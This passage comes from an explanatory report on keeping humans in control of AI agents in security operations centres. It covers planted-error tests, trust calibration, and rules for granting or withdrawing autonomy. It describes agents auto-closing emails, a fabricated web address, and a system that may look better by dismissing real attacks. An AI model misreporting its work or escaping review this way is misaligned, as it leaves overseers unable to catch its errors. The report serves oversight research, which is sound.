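The unaware group had the same queue as the aware group but no verdicts or explanations, so comparing the two shows the effect of displaying them. Bono measured productivity as malicious emails found per minute, assuming that analysts would review only the emails the agent had flagged. With a perfect agent, aware analysts found 6.5 times as many per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from reviewing only flagged emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. In the three less favorable scenarios, reviewing only flagged emails accounted for 78% to 87% of the gain.

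So for a team that mainly wants speed, sorting the queue matters far more than what the screen shows about each email. But the measure has a serious weakness because it counts only the attacks that analysts find in the flagged emails. An agent that wrongly closed half of all attacks could still score well. The trial also can't separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of its explanation, because the aware group got both.

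The aware analysts saw the planted false negatives in a stretch of 20 emails where only one was malicious, while the control group saw them in a random queue where five of 25 were. Rarity alone can raise the miss rate, as noted earlier, so some of the 29-point gap between the two groups may come from the order of the emails rather than the verdicts. The unaware group's miss rate on the planted false negatives would have settled this, but Bono doesn't report it.

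### Should the agent close "harmless" emails by itself?

Microsoft's agent already closes the emails it classifies as harmless without analyst review. Bono argues that this "strikes an optimal balance between productivity and protection", because analysts who do see such emails tend to agree with the classification.

The trial's figures show how many attacks analysts could miss if emails the agent labels "harmless" are closed automatically. Suppose the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts confirm 88% of those. If they also review the "harmless" emails, they catch 54% of the attacks that the agent missed.

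$$\text{automatic closing: } 0.8 \times 0.88 \approx 0.70$$

$$\text{reviewing everything: } 0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.54 \approx 0.81$$

The table applies these rates to 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious, about the same share as in the Microsoft sample. The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes, so the table treats them as minutes.

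| Per 1,000 emails | Agent closes "harmless" emails | Analysts review everything with the agent | Analysts work without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found, out of 120 | 84 | 97 | 95 |
| False alarms | 13 | 133 | 311 |
| Analyst time | 5 hours | 32 hours | 39 hours |

Reviewing everything finds 13 more attacks than automatic closing but takes 27 more hours. Each extra attack found takes about two hours and comes with nine false alarms. Many security teams could find more attacks by spending those two hours on other alerts, so automatic closing is a reasonable choice for ordinary phishing reports. It is harder to defend for emails to people who can authorize payments, because a single miss can be very expensive.

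But the paper is wrong to suggest that the choice doesn't reduce protection. With the agent at 80%, average recall was 79% in the control group and 70% with automatic closing. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 points. This is not statistically significant, but the trial was small and the loss could still be real. Bono had also planned to check whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points, and the estimate falls outside it.

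The paper's headline improvement in accuracy, 77%, assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With automatic closing, the agent would need to catch about 90% of attacks to match analysts working alone (0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79). Microsoft benefits if buyers assume the agent is error-free. The agent may well have improved since the trial, so a buyer should ask for its current recall or measure it.

A full review may find fewer extra attacks in daily work than it did in the test, which would favor automatic closing. The planted false negatives were emails that the agent had judged correctly, and its real mistakes are probably harder for people to spot too. In daily work, far fewer than one "harmless" verdict in 20 may be wrong, and analysts may check less carefully than they did in a paid test of 25 emails. However, automatic closing gives attackers more reason to trick the agent.

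When the agent closes emails automatically, analysts see only the emails it flagged, so their review can only lower the number of attacks found. For every 25 emails in the trial, aware analysts wrongly dismissed about 0.48 real attacks and correctly dismissed about 0.46 false alarms. A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. When analysts with 90% accuracy reviewed all of a system's alerts instead of 12% of them, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. For actions that are easy to undo, such as quarantining an email, it may be better to let the agent act and have people look for missed attacks in a sample of the emails it would close.

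### How common attacks should be

A test in which half the alerts are attacks is quick to run, but the results may not carry over to work where attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) varied the share of false alarms. Fifty-two volunteers, mostly students, each decided which of 50 alarms to escalate to a senior analyst. The alarms were about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

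| Average per person | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

The lower base rate could explain nearly all of the fall in precision, as in the earlier triage example. Someone who escalated 78% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms in both groups would have a precision of 80% in the first and 39% in the second. A test report should therefore give the share of attacks missed and the share of false alarms escalated, not just precision.

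People in the second group took longer over each alarm, which is better evidence that false alarms affected their behavior than the difference in escalations. They escalated fewer attacks, but the drop was not statistically significant. However, each person in that group saw only seven attacks, and the data are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a loss of about 20 points. The paper suggests that detection may suffer mainly when attacks are very rare, and cites an email experiment that found such an effect when 99% of messages were harmless.

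Planted cases can also change how people judge the other cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people on a medical labeling platform decided whether images showed cancerous blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people got feedback on those. The share of these known images that showed cancerous cells was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Among the remaining images, the share was always 20%, but participants in the 50% group missed fewer of the cancerous cells there and raised more false alarms.

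If planted attacks are more common in the test than real attacks are at work, analysts will probably be more alert during the test. A miss rate measured before deployment is therefore likely to be lower than the rate at work. The comparison between analysts with and without the AI is less affected, because both groups see the same share of attacks.

### How many planted errors a test needs

The margin of error around a miss rate depends on the number of planted errors, *n*, and on the miss rate itself, *p*:

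$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the Microsoft trial, *p* was 46% and *n* was 56, so the margin is about 13 points, and analysts in general might miss from 33% to 59% of such errors. The 29-point gap between the aware and control groups has a margin of about 17 points. The harmful effect is clear, but the margin is too wide to tell whether it is moderate or huge.

The table shows how many planted false negatives are needed to answer different questions, calculated with standard formulas. The comparisons between groups allow a 5% risk of a false finding and a 20% risk of missing a real difference.

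| What the team wants to do | Planted attacks needed |
|---|---|
| Measure one group's miss rate to within 10 points | About 95 |
| Measure it to within 5 points | About 380 |
| Detect a rise from 17% to 46% | About 37 per group |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 30% | About 290 per group |
| Show that the AI adds less than 10 points to a miss rate of 20%, if it really adds none | About 200 per group |
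| Show that it adds less than 3 points | About 2,200 per group |

A useful minimum is about 100 planted false negatives per group, plus a similar number of planted false positives if the team also wants to measure rubber-stamping. That is enough to reveal a problem as large as the one in the Microsoft trial, but not enough to prove that a system is safe. A team that wants to reject a system for raising the miss rate by 10 percentage points needs at least 200 per group, and almost no team could plant enough errors to test for the three-point band that Bono mentioned.

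Few teams have 100 analysts, so each person will have to judge several planted errors. These count for less than the same number spread over more people, because a careless analyst tends to be careless every time. If each analyst sees *m* planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between the same analyst's responses to different planted errors, which is only a guess, 100 planted errors provide about as much information as 71 independent ones if 20 analysts see five each, and about as much as 53 if 10 analysts see ten each. Adding analysts from another shift helps more than showing the same analysts more errors.

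A test also needs enough correct verdicts to measure *d′* precisely. Gan and Gan calculate that in their example, a test with 100 cases with errors and 100 without has a standard error of about 0.25, and that increasing the cases without errors to 400 reduces it to 0.16. The smaller test would be far too imprecise to detect the difference between 1.18 and 1.34 in the Microsoft trial.

If one "harmless" verdict in 20 is a planted error, as in the Microsoft trial, a test with 100 planted errors requires 2,000 verdicts, or 33 hours of work at a minute each. At the realistic rate of one in 892, the same test would take nearly 1,500 hours. The only practical way to test people at a rate closer to the real one is to plant errors in their daily work and collect the results over months.

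### Airport screening

Airports have done this for decades. Threat image projection inserts pictures of fictional bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects differences in skill rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is sufficient for comparing groups. Decisions with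 consequences for individuals call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Over the whole period, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per person in each half-year, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

Screeners' scores rose over time because they got better at finding the fictional threats. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, and the data can't show which. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the scores can't distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones.

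Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones.

Part of the reason is that some fictional threats are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 professional screeners. About one in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. This raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Threats placed in nearly empty bags or trays, which a real attacker would avoid, distorted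 the rate more. Leaving those images out lowered it by about 10 percentage points.

A SOC can make the same mistakes. A planted alert might have an odd timestamp or an explanation in the wrong style, and analysts would learn to spot these flaws. Even a flawless planted alert will make analysts seem more skilled than they are if it describes a crude attack. Testers should hide planted attacks among busy accounts and legitimate programs, as real intruders do, and retire the ones that everybody catches.

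### Objections to planting errors in live work

The most serious objection is that a planted error could do real harm. An analyst who believes a planted false positive might isolate a working payment server, and an analyst investigating a planted attack might overlook a real one. Airports limit this danger by revealing each fictional threat as soon as the screener responds. Security software could likewise reveal the test when the analyst clicks "isolate", before it sends the command. Planted false negatives should be simulated attacks or copies of old ones, never live attacks with altered verdicts.

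Planted errors also make the system look worse than it is. If 2% of an analyst's 200 daily alerts carry planted errors, the analyst sees four a day, but sees a real mistake among the "harmless" verdicts only about once a week. An analyst who couldn't tell them apart would think the system makes mistakes about 20 times as often as it does, and would trust it too little. Revealing each planted error afterward lets people tell them from real ones, though none of these studies checked whether they do. The results of Epping and colleagues suggest that planted errors would also lead people to raise more false alarms, which may be acceptable for a team that was missing attacks.

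Analysts may resent being deceived by their employer. Telling them that errors will be planted, but not when, removes much of the deception and need not spoil the measurement. The airport's screeners knew about the fictional threats, and their scores on these threats still predicted their results in covert tests. The UK regulator's guidance lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful.

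Using the scores against individuals is harder to justify. At four planted errors a day, an analyst would need about 54 working days to reach 214 errors, the average number needed at the airport for a reliability of 0.8, and a SOC could need more. Scores for the whole team become useful much sooner. If many analysts miss the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the training than the analysts themselves.

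Analysts may also start to treat anything odd as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fictional images may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fictional image, so they consider covert tests a necessary addition. The equivalent for security analysts is an exercise where hired attackers break into the company's systems without warning them.

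Simulating attacks in a SOC's raw data tests the AI system as well as the analysts, while changing the system's verdict tests only the analysts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. A SOC could calculate the same figure for simulated attacks. If the system misses 20% of them and analysts miss 46% of those, about 9% get past both. That figure excludes any attacks that the system flags but analysts dismiss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds a periodic test of how many planted faults people catch without the AI, which would show whether they are losing that skill.

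Planted errors help only if someone uses the results. The US government's audit office found that airports were not sending their threat image results to a national database every year as required, partly because of incompatible software, and that the gaps limited what the security agency could do with the data (GAO, 2016). A SOC needs someone to collect the results. It also needs to tag every planted alert in its records so that nobody later counts the alert as a real attack or trains a model on its false verdict.

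## Changing the level of autonomy after deployment

A team that requires approval before its system isolates a laptop will probably want to drop that step eventually, often because nothing has gone wrong for months. If nobody has looked for mistakes, that is weak evidence that the system is reliable. Trust also tends to grow with use, so the team needs a way to tell whether the system is reliable enough for more autonomy or people have only become used to it.

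### How users change their habits

Users of Anthropic's programming agent give it more freedom as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%, according to a report by the technology news site The Decoder on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

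These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has switched approvals off has to watch and step in. More interruptions may therefore reflect a change in how people supervise rather than closer supervision. To show that the extra trust was deserved, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful actions each group stopped.

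Trust is also only one possible reason for the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may be adjusting the default settings to their taste as they learn the product. People who disliked the agent presumably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced users who remain are mostly people it served well.

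### An AI companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows the growing use of an AI agent in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as junior analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built the agent, called "Companion", to fit the job. It looks up evidence in the SOC's logs and databases, then drafts the report that an analyst files to close a ticket (the record of an alert). It can't close tickets or change settings, so it remained at the decision support level throughout.

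Other experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion during the last four months. The paper analyzes 108 tickets from six of them, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

| What the analyst kept from the draft | Tickets, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 (67%) |
| The recommendation, including "do nothing" | 74 (69%) |

The paper's headline figure of 91% overstates how far analysts accepted the Companion's judgment. They often kept its evidence but changed its conclusion. By the paper's counts, they changed the verdict on 36 tickets, 34 of them toward "harmless". Usually the Companion had been uncertain and the analyst had information it lacked. For example, 15 of the alerts concerned a tunneling service that generally looks suspicious but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices.

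The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright on only seven tickets. Each time, the Companion called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear AI error and the other six judgment calls. In the clear error, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as though it were on the computer. On another ticket, the Companion invented a web address, and the analyst caught the mistake by asking where the address came from.

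Banstola and colleagues say these observations seem to ease the concern about overtrust. The analysts clearly read the drafts but, judging by the paper's counts, they also accepted all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts, where a mistake would be most dangerous. All 38 may have been right, but nobody checked them independently. The analysts had the Companion's draft before they decided, so a mistake they shared with it would look like agreement. They also chose which tickets to give it. Because the tool was unofficial and they used it at their own risk, they may have been more careful than with an approved product.

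Analysts barely used the Companion in its first four weeks. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, its use began to rise, reaching 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks. The screenshots were good evidence that a lookup had happened, because the Companion's text-only model could not have produced the images, but they could not show that the lookup was relevant. In the malware error, the page about the malware was genuine but unrelated to the computer.

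Analysts could also write their own instructions for the Companion. On tickets where they did, the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues link this customization to greater trust, but the similarity may be higher simply because analysts have less to edit when a draft already follows their preferred layout.

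The deployment gives analysts good reason to trust the Companion to collect evidence, but much less reason to trust its "harmless" verdicts. It would not justify letting the Companion close tickets.

### CyberAlly

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, describe an AI assistant that gained autonomy as people came to trust it. They tested the assistant, CyberAlly, which was built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, in war games on a simulated port. Attackers tried to falsify the readings of depth sensors, sabotage a conveyor belt and disrupt automated trains, while a team of defenders worked with CyberAlly to stop them.

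At first, the defenders checked everything CyberAlly flagged. As it continued to perform well, they began to step in only when necessary, and by the last scenario it handled most routine work by itself. The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

These results show growing trust and faster work, but not whether the trust was deserved. The case study doesn't measure trust or report how many attacks CyberAlly missed, and a system can halve its false positives by dismissing more alerts of every kind, including real attacks. The paper calls misclassifications "rare" without counting them. CyberAlly's developers had also trained it partly on data from five exercises in the same project, so it may do worse in an unfamiliar network.

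Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy to allow:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is trust, all from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the task is fairly complex (0.6) and the risk is at its maximum (1). If trust is 0.2, autonomy is 0.36, which the paper classes as decision support. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.92, which is full automation. At a trust of 1, risk no longer affects autonomy.

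The paper estimates *T* from explainability as well as past performance and uncertainty, so a system could gain autonomy by giving better explanations, without making fewer mistakes. The formula might be safe if *T* measured only the system's reliability. The earlier comparison of costs avoids this problem because it uses the share of warnings that turn out to be real.

### Whether experience improves judgment

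People's reliance on AI does not rise or fall steadily with their general experience of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. They made a first choice, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

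When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot are more balanced.

The curve fits that explanation, but it combines switches that fixed a mistake with switches that caused one. A figure in the appendix separates them and shows that, among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that fixed a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. That suggests better judgment, at least in this group.

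"Background" here meant things like reading about AI, using AI applications and having programmed, not months of work with one tool, so the study doesn't show how an analyst's reliance will change over time. It does suggest that giving new analysts a short introduction to AI could leave them more inclined to follow it than giving them none. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched less often on AI advice (18%) than people who got none right (over 25%).

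Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied non-experts on two security tasks. Thirty-four people looked for phishing emails, and 24 with some training in computer science looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. A few people did both tasks. Participants judged half the cases alone and half with a chatbot.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
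| Phishing: precision | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Phishing: recall | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Intrusion: precision | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Intrusion: recall | 59% | 50% | 75% |

The biggest improvement was in recall on the intrusion task, where people missed 25% of attacks with the chatbot, compared with 41% when working alone. Everyone did that task alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Each person also judged only four traffic samples. In the phishing task, people who started with the chatbot kept improving when they later worked alone. Tariq and colleagues suggest the chatbot taught them something, but people who started alone improved too.

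Across both tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after seeing correct advice, ignored correct advice 14 times, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 8 times. In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the chatbot were nearly five times as high when it stated its conclusion confidently. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4. Current models are far stronger and make fewer mistakes, but a confident tone could still mislead people who have no better way to judge the answer. A new analyst's growing comfort with a system is therefore poor evidence that it should be given more autonomy.

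### A rule for granting more autonomy

Many teams lack the records they would need to decide whether to change an AI system's level of autonomy. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page reports that 79% of security operations centers use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In a separate 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, nearly half of respondents said AI had saved time and money by reducing manual work. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that organizations less often track a measure based on the share of real threats.

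A simple calculation shows how much evidence a clean record provides. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a system misses no more than 1% of attacks, a team therefore needs to see it catch about 300 real attacks without a miss. Harmless alerts don't count toward the 300 because they contain no attack to miss. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in the Microsoft sample, the team needs about 2,500 reported emails. In the earlier triage example, with ten real attacks among 1,000 alerts a day, the team needs 30,000 alerts, which take 30 days to arrive.

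Requiring a perfect record can reject good systems. A system that misses 0.5% of attacks is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 attacks in a test. The team can allow a few misses if it tests the system on more attacks.

| Misses allowed | Real attacks needed for a 1% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 |
| 1 | About 475 |
| 2 | About 630 |
| 3 | About 775 |

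With three misses allowed in 775 attacks, the same system would pass about 46% of the time. The team has to choose a row before testing starts, because extending the test until the system passes raises the chance of approving a bad system above 5%.

The 1% limit is an example. Microsoft's phishing agent would miss it by a wide margin, and so would the analysts who worked without the agent. A team could reasonably base its limit on how well its own analysts perform and how much damage a missed attack would do.

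When a system isolates machines, the relevant error is isolating one wrongly, and the evidence needed depends on the action. With the invented costs used earlier, isolating the payment server without approval made sense if more than 40% of warnings were real. If 27 of the last 50 warnings about the server were real attacks, the team could be about 95% confident that the true share of real warnings is above 40%. For the laptop, the threshold was 2.4%, so a far lower share would be enough.

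The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that someone knows what each one really was. The team learns little more from three hundred copies of the same phishing email than from one, so it should count attack campaigns instead of messages.

The Companion's deployment was successful but fell far short of meeting the rule. By the paper's counts, analysts closed 24 of the 108 tickets as malicious, and the Companion had called none of them harmless. Even if every final verdict was correct, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 12%. At the pace of those three months, collecting 300 attacks would take about three years. Simulated attacks could shorten the wait, though they may be easier to detect than real ones.

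Before it grants any autonomy, a team can collect this evidence by having people continue to make the decisions while the system records what it would have done. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* quotes Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, as saying that training can teach people to run a system in parallel "long enough to see where it drifts".

Each increase in autonomy should cover one action on one kind of machine and go up one level at a time. The team should allow it only if:

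- the upper bound on the relevant error is below a limit that the team set in advance
- the evidence is recent and comes from the current version of the system
- a named person is responsible for the decision and can reverse it
- the team can still detect mistakes at the new level

Once a system closes alerts by itself, nobody sees the attacks it missed, so its record will look perfect. The team therefore has to keep planting errors and having people investigate a random sample of closed alerts.

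### After the system makes a mistake

In the SANS survey of 536 practitioners, two-thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times, Help Net Security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The share of organizations using AI rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, which may explain some of the increase in reported shortcomings. Vendors including Google and Microsoft sponsored the survey, according to the SANS Institute, though these results do little to promote their products.

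*Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) reports similar problems in a survey of 856 professionals by ISC2, which certifies security workers. Eighty-nine percent had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes, 65% were spending more time deciding when to trust AI, and 63% were spending more time checking its output.

Neither survey gives an error rate. An analyst who sees 200 verdicts a day sees about 44,000 in a year, so even a system that was right 99.99% of the time would be wrong about four times a year. The extra checking may be worthwhile, depending on how many mistakes it catches, which these figures don't measure.

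People may lose more trust after a mistake than the mistake justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* cites research in which people distrusted an AI system more after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. If a system catches 300 attacks in a row and then misses one, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%, which is too small an increase to justify abandoning it.

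That calculation assumes the miss was bad luck. If the system missed the intruder on the accountant's laptop because it always accepts a valid signature, it will also miss the next intruder who uses a legitimate program. Analysts should then stop trusting its "harmless" verdicts on that kind of alert, but they have no new reason to doubt its verdicts on phishing emails. So the team needs to find the cause of the miss before telling analysts how much to worry.

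There is little evidence on what restores trust after a mistake. The most relevant experiment is in *Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason. People worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI whose main version was right 71% of the time. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

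Trust affected which mistakes the doctors made. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason then made the interface respond to each person's latest rating.

| Trust rating | What the interface did | Effect at that level of trust |
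|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Gave reasons for the AI's answer | People rejected less correct advice (a reduction of 13% to 31%) |
| Below 5 | Displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons the answer might be wrong | People accepted less wrong advice (a reduction of 10% to 23%) |
| Above 8 | Made people wait 10 seconds before deciding | People accepted less wrong advice |

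Explaining the AI's answer on every problem worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Timing seems to matter, perhaps because people who already trust a system take its explanations as further reason to agree. But Srinivasan and Thomason judged the explanations by people's decisions, so the results don't show whether the explanations repaired trust.

A SOC would have trouble copying this design. Analysts rarely learn the right answer immediately, and they won't rate their trust 200 times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behavior instead, but couldn't do so accurately. High trust isn't always a problem. A rating of 9 is too high for an AI that is wrong on 29% of problems, but may be right for a "harmless" verdict that is correct 891 times out of 892.

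It would make more sense for an interface to respond to the gap between people's trust and the system's reliability. For example, it could show more contrary evidence to analysts whose monthly estimates of the error rate are too low. Nobody seems to have tested this in a SOC.

After a serious mistake, a team should tell analysts what went wrong, which alerts it affects, what has changed and how the corrected system performed when retested. Reassurance without a fix could restore analysts' trust while the fault remains. Analysts' use of the Companion rose sharply after it began attaching screenshots, although its underlying analysis had not changed.

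### When to reduce autonomy

Some systems reduce their autonomy automatically. Anthropic reports that Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A SOC can set similar triggers in advance, so that staff don't have to debate during an attack whether the system should keep its permissions.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Response |
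|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model, or the team changes its instructions, tools or data | Earlier results describe a different system | Require approval until the new version passes the tests |
| Attackers adopt a new method | Past attacks no longer represent current ones | Send alerts of that kind to a person |
| The share of alerts that are real attacks jumps | More "harmless" verdicts are wrong | Stop closing alerts automatically |
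| The system misses four of 100 attacks under a 1% limit | This would happen only about 2% of the time if the limit still held | Suspend the permission and look for a common cause |
| Wrongful isolations reach the daily cap | The system may be faulty, or an attacker may be triggering them | Require approval for further isolations |
| Analysts catch fewer planted errors or rarely open the records | People are checking less than the team assumed | Send them fewer requests and retrain them |

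Model updates are the easiest sign to act on. Mohsin and colleagues list retraining and "model drift", a gradual loss of performance, among the difficulties of using their framework in practice. The Companion's model and instructions also changed during its deployment, so its 108 tickets cover more than one version of the system. A team can keep a set of past attacks and run each new version on them overnight, without using any analysts' time. It should keep those attacks from the vendor and regularly add recent ones, or the system may pass only because its developers tuned it to the test. A contract that requires notice of updates would give the team time to test each one.

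New attack methods can justify less autonomy for one action and more for another. Bromiley told Help Net Security about an intrusion in which the attackers went from exploring the network to spreading through it within minutes, using scripts that an AI had probably written. Attackers that fast can do more damage while the system waits for a person, which is a reason to let it isolate laptops without approval. But the system is also more likely to mistake a new method for normal activity, so the team might keep automatic isolation and stop letting the system close alerts on its own.

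Taking autonomy away should usually require less evidence than granting it. A team that suspends automatic closing for a week and finds nothing wrong has lost some working time, but waiting for statistical proof that the system is missing attacks may give intruders time to steal data that nobody can recover.

Analysts also need to be able to take work back from the AI. Reviewing the 892 "harmless" verdicts in the triage example would take about 15 hours a day at a minute each, so the team must know in advance who would do it and which alerts they would check first. Those analysts would also need to remember how to review alerts themselves. Near the end of the study, one of the Companion's heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A team could schedule an occasional shift without the AI to keep analysts in practice and find out how many alerts they can handle if the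 system has to be switched off.
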